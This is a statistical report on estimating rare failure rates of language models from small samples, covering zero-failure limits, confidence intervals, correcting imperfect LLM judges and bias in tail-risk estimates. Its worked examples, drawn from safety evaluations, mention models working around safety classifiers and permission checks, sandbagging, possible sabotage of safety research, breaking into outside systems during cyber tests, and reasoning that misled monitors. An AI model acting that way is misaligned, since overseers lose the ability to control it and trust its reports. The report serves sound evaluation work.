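# Estimating rare-failure rates from finite samples, and the bias this brings into optimization

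## What is estimated, and what a small test can see

Estimating a rare-failure rate means using a limited number of trials to work out how often a system fails in a way that it almost never does. For a language model, a trial is a prompt and the model's output. The failure can be anything a developer wants to rule out, such as instructions for making a poison or a false report about a tool the model used. Estimation is difficult mostly because tests are so much smaller than deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) say that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

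Suppose each use fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is then 1−(1−p)^n. If p is one in a million, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. The chance rises to 63% for a million uses and 95% for three million, and a billion uses produce about a thousand failures on average. When np is well below one, the chance of at least one failure is close to np, but this approximation breaks down as np approaches one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies it in a footnote to a million daily queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and gets 1. That is the average number of failures per day, while the chance of at least one is 63%.

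Much larger tests can measure rarer failures, but they still have a lower limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays real conversations with an unreleased model. The studies used about 1.3 million conversations, but the company does not expect to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion users. If a billion users each sent one message, a behavior that occurs once in 200,000 messages would occur about 5,000 times. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million.

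Most safety tests are far smaller than that. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite one that found no cases of the target misbehavior in 2,800 rollouts (complete runs of the model). In their own example, 2,000 rollouts of a model fine-tuned to write secure code typically contain no failures either, and they comment that "zero is not a rate". Observing no failures only supports an upper limit on the failure rate.

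The first question is how far off an estimate from a small sample is, and in which direction. The second is how that error affects optimization when a developer trains a model on the estimate or uses it to choose between models. Direction matters because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, underestimates cause real failure modes to be missed, while overestimates raise false alarms or misdirect auditing effort.

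### Five measures on twenty losses

A loss is a number attached to each outcome, with higher numbers worse. A yes-or-no failure is the special case in which the loss takes only the values 0 and 1. Imagine a model with just 20 equally likely outcomes, whose losses are these:

| Loss | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 24 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outcomes | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

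The ordinary mean is 6, a figure that gives little hint of the 50.

The *failure probability* p is the chance that one draw from a stated distribution of inputs and outputs is a failure. If any loss above 40 counts as a failure, p is 1/20, or 0.05.

The next two measures depend on a *tail fraction* α, the share of outcomes counted as the worst. With α = 0.1, these are the worst two of the 20 outcomes. The *tail quantile*, called value at risk or VaR in finance, is the loss that outcomes exceed with probability α. Here it is 10, since two outcomes are worse than 10. (Any number from 10 up to just under 24 would fit this definition, and the convention is to take the smallest.) The *tail mean*, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst fraction α, so here it is (24 + 50)/2 = 37. Making the worst loss larger raises the tail mean but not the tail quantile.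 If the 50 were 5,000, the tail mean would be 2,512 and the tail quantile would still be 10.

The last measure is the *expected maximum of n draws*, which is the worst loss among n independent draws, averaged over many repetitions. If F(x) is the probability that one draw is at most x, then the maximum of n draws is at most x with probability F(x)^n, which determines the average. For the table, the expected maximum is 10.4 with two draws, 28.8 with ten and 38.9 with twenty. Even twenty draws from the twenty outcomes miss the 50 about 36% of the time, because outcomes can repeat. Unlike the other measures, this one depends on how much people use the model.

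For a yes-or-no loss, some of these measures add no information beyond the failure rate p. With p = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the tail quantile is 0 and the tail mean is p/α = 0.5. The quantile is 0 whenever failures are rarer than α, however severe they are. Many texts label the same quantile by 1−α (a "95% VaR" has α = 0.05), and work that starts from rewards or returns looks at the low end of the distribution. In this report, α is the share of outcomes counted as the worst, and high values are bad.

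The stated distribution in the definition of p may differ from the one the model meets in deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on OpenAI's replay method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute the miss mainly to differences between the replay environment and the production system. More samples don't fix this kind of error, because they come from the wrong distribution too.

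### Which prompt arrives, and which output the model samples

A language model usually picks each token at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The prompt that a user sends also varies by chance. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given prompt produces the behavior its *elicitation probability*. The overall failure probability is the average of the elicitation probabilities over the prompts that users send.

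An average failure rate of one in 10,000 can arise in very different ways. At one extreme, a single prompt makes up one ten-thousandth of the traffic and fails every time, while all other prompts never fail. At the opposite extreme, every prompt has the same one in 10,000 chance of failing.

| | One bad prompt | Small risk on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure probability | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
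| Chance of a failure in 10,000 prompts, one output each | 63% | 63% |
| Chance of a failure in 1,000 prompts, ten outputs each | 9.5% | 63% |
| Largest elicitation probability among 10,000 prompts | 1, if the bad prompt is among them (63%); otherwise 0 | 0.0001 |

A test that takes one output per randomly drawn prompt cannot distinguish the two cases at any sample size, yet they call for different remedies. A developer who finds the bad prompt can block it, and an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly, but there is no such prompt when the risk is spread evenly. Jones and colleagues use separate measures for this. *Worst-query risk* is the largest elicitation probability among n prompts (the last row of the table). *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of n prompts yields the behavior when the model answers each once (the second row). They also track the elicitation probability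 that only the top 1/n of prompts reach, which is a tail quantile with α = 1/n and the elicitation probability as the loss. They extrapolate the growth of this quantile with n to deployment scale.

Real models seem to have plenty of both kinds of risk. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak (a prompt crafted to get around a model's safeguards). They first took one "greedy" output per request, always choosing the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 outputs per request. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 1.6% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and from 1% to 27% for Microsoft's Phi-4. These figures depend on an automated judge, and with 10,000 samples per request, even rare errors by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one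 in 10,000 harmless outputs would mark 63% of requests as having a harmful output even if none did. Much of the increase is probably real, but the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

The wording of a request also matters a great deal. The same researchers had another model rewrite each request 25 times without changing its meaning or trying to trick anyone. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewrite. Picking the largest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such a gap somewhat, but sampling answers to the highest-estimate rewrites directly did produce harmful outputs in fewer attempts.

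The split has an exact form. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes the total variance of a test score as *data variance*, which comes from the choice of questions, plus *prediction variance*, which comes from the model's varying outputs to a fixed question. With m prompts and K outputs for each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

(data variance + prediction variance / K) / m.

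Extra outputs per prompt shrink only the second term. In the case of the single bad prompt, that term is already zero, so repeated outputs don't help. Wang found that the prediction part is typically the larger one when comparing two models on ordinary capability benchmarks, so repeated sampling helps a lot there. We can't safely assume the same for rare harms. Jones and colleagues observe that risk is often concentrated in the few queries with the largest elicitation probabilities, and where that holds, a tester with a fixed budget gains more from new prompts than from more outputs from the same ones.

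### Estimators and their errors

An *estimator* is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at some true value. The simplest one here is *naive sampling*, which draws from the model as people will use it, then counts the failures or averages the losses. The *bias* of an estimator is its average guess over repeated samples minus the true value. Its *variance* measures how widely the guesses scatter around their average. An estimator is *consistent* if its guesses converge to the true value as the sample grows, but they can still be far off with a sample of a thousand.

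Naive counting is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true failure rate p, but a single estimate can be far off when failures are rare. If p is one in a million and each test has 1,000 trials, the estimate is 0 in about 999 tests out of 1,000. In the remaining test it is at least 0.001, which is at least a thousand times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues note that to keep the relative error fixed, the number of samples has to grow in inverse proportion to the failure rate.

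Estimators of tail measures can also be biased, because they use *order statistics*, which are the sample's values sorted by size. For example, suppose we use the largest of ten draws from the table of losses to estimate the tail mean for α = 0.1. The estimate averages 28.8 and the true value is 37, so the estimator has a bias of −8.2, which makes the model look safer than it is.

### Two ways to get a gradient from samples

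Training a model means adjusting its parameters, written θ, to lower some average loss. The *gradient* is the list of rates at which that average changes as each parameter changes, and an optimizer repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. The exact average can't be computed, so the optimizer uses a gradient estimated from a batch of samples. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods for estimating it, most of which differentiate one of two things.

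One way to estimate the gradient is the *pathwise* estimator, which differentiates the loss itself. We write the sample x as a smooth function of θ and some noise ε that does not depend on θ, differentiate the loss f(x) with respect to θ, and average over the noise. This requires a loss with a useful derivative, but the loss for a yes-or-no failure is flat at 0 or 1 nearly everywhere, so its derivative there is zero.

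The other route leaves the loss alone and differentiates the probability P(x; θ) of drawing each sample. The average loss is the sum of P(x; θ) f(x) over all x, and its gradient is the sum of f(x) ∇P(x; θ). Since the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log P = ∇P / P, one can replace ∇P by P ∇log P, and the sum becomes an average again:

∇E[f(x)] = E[f(x) ∇log P(x; θ)].

We can therefore estimate the gradient of the expected loss by drawing samples, weighting the gradient of each one's log-probability by its loss, and averaging. This is the *score-function* estimator, called REINFORCE in reinforcement learning. It needs only the value of the loss, and it works for discrete as well as continuous variables, as *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes. That suits language models, because their outputs are strings of tokens and the log-probability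 of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

The score-function estimate can have much higher variance than the pathwise estimate. Let x be normal with mean θ and variance 1, and let the loss be x². The true gradient is 2θ. The pathwise estimate from one sample is 2x, with variance 4. The score-function estimate is x²(x − θ), which has the same average, but its variance is 30 at θ = 1. Subtracting a constant, called a *baseline*, from the loss leaves the estimate's average unchanged because ∇log P averages to zero. With the mean loss of 2 as the baseline, the variance drops to 18.

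The estimator can also be wrong without visible signs. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of x drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, with x itself as the loss. The true gradient is 1/2, but the score-function estimator averages −1/2 because its derivation assumes that the range of x does not depend on θ.

This estimator handles rare failures poorly even when it is valid. With a yes-or-no loss and no baseline, only failing samples contribute to the gradient estimate, so when p is one in a million, about 999 in every 1,000 batches of 1,000 samples give an estimate of exactly zero. This error is random and averages out over enough steps. Mohamed and colleagues rely on the estimator's unbiasedness to guarantee that such training converges. A biased estimate errs in the same direction step after step, so the optimizer moves toward the minimum of a different quantity, the *surrogate objective*,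 which is what the small batches measure on average.

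## Counting failures when there are few or none

Counting failures gives an unbiased estimate, so its error is all scatter, and the scatter has a simple formula. Suppose n independent trials produce k failures, and we estimate the failure probability as k/n. Each trial is a 0 or a 1 with variance p(1−p), so the average of n trials has variance p(1−p)/n. The square root of this is the *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Dividing it by p gives the relative standard error:

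√((1−p)/(np)).

When failures are rare, 1−p is close to 1, so the relative error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures in n trials. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, however small p is. At p = 10⁻⁵, that takes about ten million trials.

*SCARCE* (2026) illustrates this arithmetic with simulated traffic to Llama-3.1-8B, in which one interaction in a thousand comes from an automated jailbreaking program. The overall failure rate is around 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, and the paper estimates that measuring it to 10% precision would take one to ten million plain samples. Even the reference value it uses to check its own estimator, which needs fewer samples, has a standard error of around 10⁻⁵, about as large as the failure rate at the low end of that range.

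### When no trial fails

Most safety tests never get near 100 failures, and many get none. The useful question is then how high the failure rate could be without the test showing it. If the true rate is p, all n trials pass with probability (1−p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996.

A system that has no failures in 3,000 trials could still have a failure rate of one in 1,000. At ten million uses a day, that would be 10,000 failures a day, though the true number may be far lower.

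The 95% in this limit means that if the true failure rate p were any higher, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Reading it as the probability that the model's failure rate is below the limit requires a prior belief about p. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, the corresponding limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is practically the same. The limit also holds only for one model tested once, not for a model picked from twenty because it had the fewest failures.

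Ruling out a failure rate of p takes far fewer trials than measuring it, 3/p instead of 100/p. But for a model to have a 90% chance of passing with no failures, the expected number of failures must be about 0.105, so its true failure rate has to be 28 times lower than the limit that the test supports. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials to show that a model's failure rate is below one in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 3,000, the developer will still see at least one failure 63% of the time.

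### Intervals and where they miss

A test with a few failures needs a lower limit as well. A rule for computing 95% *confidence intervals* is meant to give intervals that contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests, and the share that actually contain it is the rule's *coverage*. The textbook interval is the estimate, k/n, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many trials are roughly normally distributed. The standard error depends on the unknown p, so the rule uses k/n in place of p. With no failures, this makes the standard error zero and shrinks the interval to the single point 0, which wrongly implies that the model cannot fail.

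Several other rules avoid this. The *Wilson* interval includes every rate within 1.96 standard errors of k/n, computing the standard error from that rate instead of from k/n. The *Clopper–Pearson* interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, the chance of k or fewer failures or the chance of k or more is below 2.5%. *Bayesian* intervals start from a prior distribution for p, update it on the data and take the middle 95% of the posterior. A uniform prior gives a Beta(k+1, n−k+1) posterior, and the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives Beta(k+½, n−k+½).

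Here are the 95% intervals for two tests of 3,000 trials, in failures per 10,000:

| Method | No failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0 | −1.3 to 21.3 |
| Wilson | 0 to 12.8 | 3.4 to 29.4 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 12.3 | 2.1 to 29.2 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1 to 12.3 | 3.6 to 29.2 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0 to 8.4 | 2.8 to 26.7 |

(The Clopper–Pearson limit at zero failures is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on the high side.)

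Recent work on language-model evaluations consistently advises against the normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that its 95% intervals covered the truth only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also covered the truth less than 95% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) scores each interval by its width plus a penalty for missing the truth. Jeffreys and Wilson scored best on simulated yes-or-no data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) rates Clopper–Pearson more favorably, finding that its coverage almost always exceeds 95% with what the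 paper considers a modest increase in width.

For rare failures, that drawback is probably acceptable. In their main simulation, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rate uniformly between 0 and 1, so only about one draw in a thousand was below 1 in 1,000. Near zero, the recommended intervals can contain the true rate much less often than they do on average. If the true rate is 2.6 in 3,000, about 7% of tests with 3,000 trials have no failures, and each of these produces a Jeffreys interval that ends below the true rate. Wilson intervals have the opposite problem at still lower rates. If the true rate is 0.17 in 3,000, 16% of tests have at least one failure, and all of these produce intervals entirely above the true rate. The normal approximation is worse than either. When a test produces one failure on average, 37% of tests have none, so coverage is at most 63%. Clopper–Pearson coverage never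 drops below 95% if the trials are independent.

### Ten outputs from one prompt are not ten prompts

That independence fails when a tester samples several outputs per prompt. Ten outputs from each of 300 prompts make 3,000 outputs but only 300 draws from the distribution of prompts. Let ρ be the correlation between two outputs from the same prompt. It equals the variance of the elicitation probability across prompts divided by p(1−p). Wang's variance formula for m prompts and K outputs each then becomes

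p(1−p)/(mK) × (1 + (K−1)ρ),

so the test is worth mK/(1 + (K−1)ρ) independent trials. For the 300 prompts this is 3,000 if every prompt carries the same risk, 545 if ρ is 0.5, and 300 if each prompt either always fails or never does.

The zero-failure limit also changes when each prompt is sampled K times. A prompt with elicitation probability q passes all K times with probability (1−q)^K, which is at most 1−q. Averaged over prompts, this is at most 1−p, where p is the mean of q, so m independent prompts all pass with probability at most (1−p)^m. The limit 3/m therefore holds however the risk is spread across prompts. With 300 prompts sampled 10 times each, it is 1%. The smaller figure of 3/(mK), here 0.1%, is correct only if every prompt has the same elicitation probability, which a test without failures can't establish.

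A common remedy is the *clustered standard error*, which adds the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of results in the same cluster. With no failures, every deviation is zero, so the correction is zero too. Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gave poor coverage in small tests that did contain failures. Only a Bayesian model that lets clusters differ in difficulty produced intervals that contained the true value at the intended rate. But that model needs a prior for how much clusters differ, and after a test with no failures, the answer depends largely on that prior.

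Repeated outputs from one prompt are the right sample for estimating that prompt's failure rate. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 outputs for each of 313 harmful requests, and Llama-3.1-8B had no failures on 26% of the requests. For each of those, the data support an upper limit on the failure rate of about three in 10,000. For estimating the failure rate on a new request, however, the 3.13 million outputs count as at most 313 draws, and the benchmark's requests are not a random sample of what users ask.

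### An unbiased estimate that is usually too low

With a failure rate of one in 10,000 and a test of 1,000 trials, the expected number of failures, np, is 0.1. About 90.5% of such tests find no failures and give an estimate of zero. The rest give estimates at least ten times the true rate, and the average over all tests is exactly the true rate. If developers published a rate only after finding a failure, the published rates would average 10.5 times the true rate. The estimates become less skewed as np grows, but 37% of tests still find no failures when np is 1.

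Adding imaginary failures to the count avoids estimates of zero but doesn't add information. Under the Jeffreys prior, for example, the posterior mean of the failure rate after k failures in n trials is (k+½)/(n+1). If 1,000 trials produce no failures, this is about one in 2,000, whether the true rate is one in 10,000 or one in a billion.

Scoring estimates is difficult for the same reason. Estimating a failure rate p by counting failures in n samples has a mean squared error of p(1−p)/n, while always answering zero has an error of p², which is lower whenever np is below about 1. Error on a logarithmic scale treats a factor of ten the same at every rate, but it is undefined for an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a loss that integrates the distance from the true probability over the range between it and the estimate, giving more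 weight to small probabilities. A small added constant keeps the loss finite at zero, and an adjustable exponent sets how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate. Changing that exponent changed which of the paper's estimators performed best, so the choice of estimator depends partly on which error the user would rather make.

### When the judge makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that every failure is labeled correctly. In large tests, the labels usually come from another language model acting as a judge. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless outputs it passes. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity labels a million outputs with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴. It flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless outputs. About 92% of its flags are therefore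 false, and the raw flag rate is about eleven times the failure rate.

Real detectors can be much worse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests a detector that ranks a random attack above a random non-attack 88% of the time. When attacks make up 0.1% of cases and the threshold is set to catch 80% of them, only one flag in 250 is correct. At that threshold, the detector flags 12% of ordinary benign runs but 39% of deliberately difficult ones, so its specificity also depends on which harmless cases it is tested on.

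If we know the judge's error rates, we can undo their effect on the average. Write f for the share of outputs flagged, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Flags come from caught failures and from false alarms, so f = Se·p + (1−Sp)(1−p). Solving for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen* estimator, which dates from 1978:

p̂ = (f + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

In the example this returns 10⁻⁴ exactly. In practice Se and Sp come from a calibration set that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the resulting variance. With n judged outputs, and m₀ harmless and m₁ failing outputs in the calibration set, it is approximately

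[f(1−f)/n + (1−p)² Sp(1−Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1−Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

More judged outputs shrink only the first term. The middle term is the problem for rare failures, because a tiny error in the specificity can be as large as p itself. Suppose the number of judged outputs is unlimited and the sensitivity is known exactly, but the calibration set has only 1,000 harmless outputs. The judge flags none of them 37% of the time, and the corrected rate is then twelve times the true rate. With one false flag, which is equally likely, the estimate is right. With two or more it is negative, and if the tester replaces negative values with zero, the estimates average almost five times the true rate. Getting the relative error down to 10% would take about 12 million hand-labelled harmless outputs, whereas counting failures directly in hand-labelled random outputs would take only one million.

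Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when a corrected judge does better than using the same labels to count failures directly. The judge in the example meets it only if the failure rate is above roughly one in 700. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

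Calibration sets are typically small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort 65,704 pairs taken from peer reviews into similar and not similar. The calibration set had 164 pairs, and GPT-5.4 wrongly called 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs similar. A Clopper–Pearson interval for that error rate runs from 0.7% to 9%, which could be narrow enough for a common category but is too wide to be useful for a rare one. The study propagates this uncertainty by redrawing sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions thousands of times. This method would fail for a judge that made no errors on the calibration set, because every redraw would give a specificity of 100%. Lee and colleagues prevent this by adding one success and one failure to each calibration count.

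*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) instead corrects the flag rate by subtracting the average gap between the judge's labels and the human labels in the calibration set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI's large-sample variance is lower than Rogan–Gladen's. But that variance is still too high for rare failures, and in the example the paper's formula gives ten times the variance of using the human labels alone. PPI++, a refined version, scales the judge's contribution to minimize variance. The best scale in the example is 0.08, which saves about 7% of the human labels.

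The two methods also make different assumptions. PPI assumes that the calibration set has the same failure rate as the test data, while Rogan–Gladen assumes only that the judge's error rates, given the true label, are the same in both. Lee and colleagues stress this advantage, which matters here because a developer may have to add extra failures to the calibration set to measure sensitivity at all. But the detector that flagged 12% of one kind of harmless case and 39% of another would have a different overall false-positive rate if the mix of harmless cases changed, which would violate Rogan–Gladen's assumption.

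The same assumption can fail between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined judges that graded two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Reusing one model's calibration for the other can make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value. Fiedler recommends checking J before trusting a correction. A high J is not enough when failures are rare, as in the worked example, where the judge's J is 0.899.

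*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate by maximum likelihood under constraints. Limits on the judge's error rates help only if they are tight compared with the failure rate p. If all we know is that the judge flags 90% of failures and at most 0.1% of harmless outputs, a flag rate of 0.109% fits any failure rate from one in 10,000 to about one in 800.

Having people review the flagged outputs is a far better use of human labels. In the example, they would check 1,090 outputs and find about 90 failures, enough for a relative error of 11%. This measures Se·p, the rate of failures that the judge catches. The failures it misses are among the outputs it passed. If people check 3,000 of those and find no failures, as many as one in 1,000 passed outputs could still be a failure, which is ten times the overall failure rate.

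In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research, and confirmed no cases. Their automated grader flagged a small share of runs, but human reviewers judged the flags they examined to be false alarms. Without confirmed sabotage, the researchers found it hard to tune the grader. Its sensitivity to real sabotage is also unknown, and no correction formula can supply it.

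### Reading a published count

Reports often give failure rates without the sample size needed to interpret them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that monitoring of internal use found the model working around safety classifiers and permission checks in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". The monitoring found no cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or overtly malicious action, but the executive summary doesn't say how many completions the company monitored. Finding no cases in 30,000 completions would limit the rate to one in 10,000, and finding none in 30 million would limit it to one in ten million.

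In a separate 2026 assessment, Anthropic does give counts of incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts where the model might have had internet access found three incidents, or one in 47,000, with a Clopper–Pearson interval from one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. The search had missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, with an interval from one in 441 million to one in 47 million.

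The two estimates differ by a factor of about 2,500, and their intervals are far from overlapping, because they describe different distributions. The 141,000 transcripts came from situations where such a failure was possible. In the wider set, a first pass found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts.

Both intervals are also too narrow, because there were far fewer independent chances for this failure than there were transcripts. One incident consisted of four runs of the same evaluation against the same target, and a single outside partner had built the evaluations behind all four incidents.

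The count may also be too low. Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts and found all four known incidents again, but four out of four is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 47%. Anthropic also tested newer monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the model's actions as part of a simulation. Incidents with such misleading reasoning are less likely to be among the known cases, so a sensitivity measured on known cases will tend to be too high.

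## Why small samples understate tail quantiles and tail means

Counting treats all failures alike, so when failures differ in severity, a developer may also want to estimate how bad the worst outcomes are, using a tail quantile or tail mean of graded losses. A count is right on average, but a sample's tail mean is never too high on average and is usually too low, by a large factor if the sample is small. The sample's tail quantile is usually too low as well, though there are exceptions.

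### The tail quantile

To estimate a tail quantile from n losses, we sort them from smallest to largest and take the one at position n(1−α), rounded up. With 1,000 losses and α = 0.01, this is the 990th smallest, or the 11th largest. Hong, Hu and Liu (2014), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk*, review how this estimator behaves. In large samples it is roughly normal around the true quantile, with variance

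α(1−α)/(n f²),

where f is the probability density of the losses at the quantile. The part without f is familiar from counting: it is the variance of the share of draws that exceed a fixed level. Dividing by f² turns an error in that share into an error in the loss. Where outcomes are sparse, a small error in the share corresponds to a long stretch of losses.

The examples are the exponential distribution with mean 1, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), and a Pareto distribution, where that chance is 1/x² for x above 1. The *tail shape* ξ, which is larger for heavier tails, is 0 for the exponential and 0.5 for the Pareto. For α = 0.01, the true quantile is 4.61 for the exponential and 10 for the Pareto. With 1,000 draws, the formula gives standard errors of 0.31 and 1.6, respectively.

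The formula assumes a positive, smooth density around the quantile. Suppose that 99% of a model's outputs have losses between 0 and 1, and the other 1% have losses between 9 and 10. For α = 0.01 the true quantile is 1. The estimate from 1,000 draws is the 11th largest loss, which is above 9 if at least 11 draws come from the upper group and close to 1 otherwise. The estimate is above 9 in 42% of tests, and a hundred times more data would hardly change that. A judge that gives whole-number scores also violates the assumption, because its scores have no density.

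In small samples the quantile estimate is usually too low. If αn is below 1, the estimate is the largest loss in the sample, and for continuous losses this is below the true quantile with probability (1−α)^n. With 64 draws and α = 0.001, that probability is 94%. The estimate's average over repeated samples is typically too low as well. For the exponential distribution with mean 1 and α = 0.01, the true quantile is 4.61, but the estimate averages 4.19 with 100 draws and 4.56 with 1,000.

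But a heavy tail can push the average estimate above the true quantile. With 100 draws from the Pareto distribution and α = 0.005, the estimate is below the true quantile of 14.1 in 61% of tests, yet it averages 17.7 because a few tests contain very large losses.

### The tail mean as a minimum

For the tail mean, the direction of the bias is a theorem. The proof uses a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced to make the tail mean easier to optimize:

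tail mean = minimum over η of { η + E[(X−η)₊]/α }.

Here X is the loss, η is a threshold we choose, and (X−η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. A small increase in η raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by P(X > η)/α times that amount. The total therefore falls while more than a fraction α of outcomes exceed η, and rises once fewer do. It is lowest at the tail quantile, where it equals the tail mean, because the tail mean is the quantile plus the average excess over it among the worst fraction α of outcomes.

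For the twenty losses in the first section and α = 0.1, thresholds of 5, 10 and 30 give values of 41.5, 37 and 40. The minimum is at 10, which is the tail quantile.

To estimate the tail mean from a sample, we replace the expectation with the average over the n draws and minimize again. The result is the average of the αn largest losses, with a partial weight on the next one if αn is not a whole number.

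Now suppose that we knew the true tail quantile and used it as η. The sample expression would then be a plain average of independent terms, so it would be unbiased for the tail mean. The actual estimator instead uses whichever η makes the expression smallest in that particular sample, so its value can't be higher than the value at the true quantile. Averaging over all samples gives

E[min over η of the sample expression] ≤ min over η of E[the sample expression] = tail mean.

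The error of −8.2 in the first section comes entirely from fitting the threshold to the same ten losses that the estimate then averages. With ten draws from the table and η fixed at 10, the estimate's mean is exactly 37. Fitting the threshold to each sample lowers the mean to 28.8.

A tester could choose the threshold on one half of the data and compute the expression on the other half. The estimate would then be too high on average rather than too low, if it is biased at all, because the expected value of the expression at any threshold is at least the tail mean. Overestimating may be better than underestimating in safety testing, although each half has only half the tail observations.

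When the losses have a smooth density and the sample is large, the size of the bias follows from the same picture. Near its minimum the expression has curvature f/α, and the bias is about half this curvature times the variance of the estimated quantile, with a minus sign:

bias ≈ −(1−α)/(2nf).

A low density at the quantile therefore makes the tail quantile noisier and the tail mean more biased.

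### How large the bias can be

Without a smooth density, we need bounds that hold for any distribution. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derived them while studying how to train models on the worst share of their data. If all losses lie between 0 and B, the average estimate falls short of the true tail mean by at most

B · min{1, 3/√(αn)}.

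We expect αn draws from the tail, so αn plays the same role here as np does in counting failures. This bound is informative only when αn is above 9, because the gap can't exceed B.

The dependence on √(αn) can't be improved in general. Consider a yes-or-no failure with loss B and a failure rate of exactly α. The worst fraction α of outcomes then consists entirely of failures, so the true tail mean is B. A sample with k failures gives an estimate of B·k/(αn), capped at B. Fewer than αn failures lower the estimate, but more than αn can't raise it above B, so the estimate is too low on average. The shortfall is 37% when αn = 1, about 12% when αn = 10 and 4% when αn = 100. This is roughly 0.4/√(αn), the same rate as the bound with a much smaller constant.

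Levy and colleagues also prove a bound that shrinks as 1/n. The *quantile function* gives the loss at each rank, with outcomes ranked from 0 (the mildest) to 1 (the worst). If its slope never exceeds G, the bias is at most G/(n+1) for every α. For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, G is 1, so the bias with 1,000 draws is at most 0.001.

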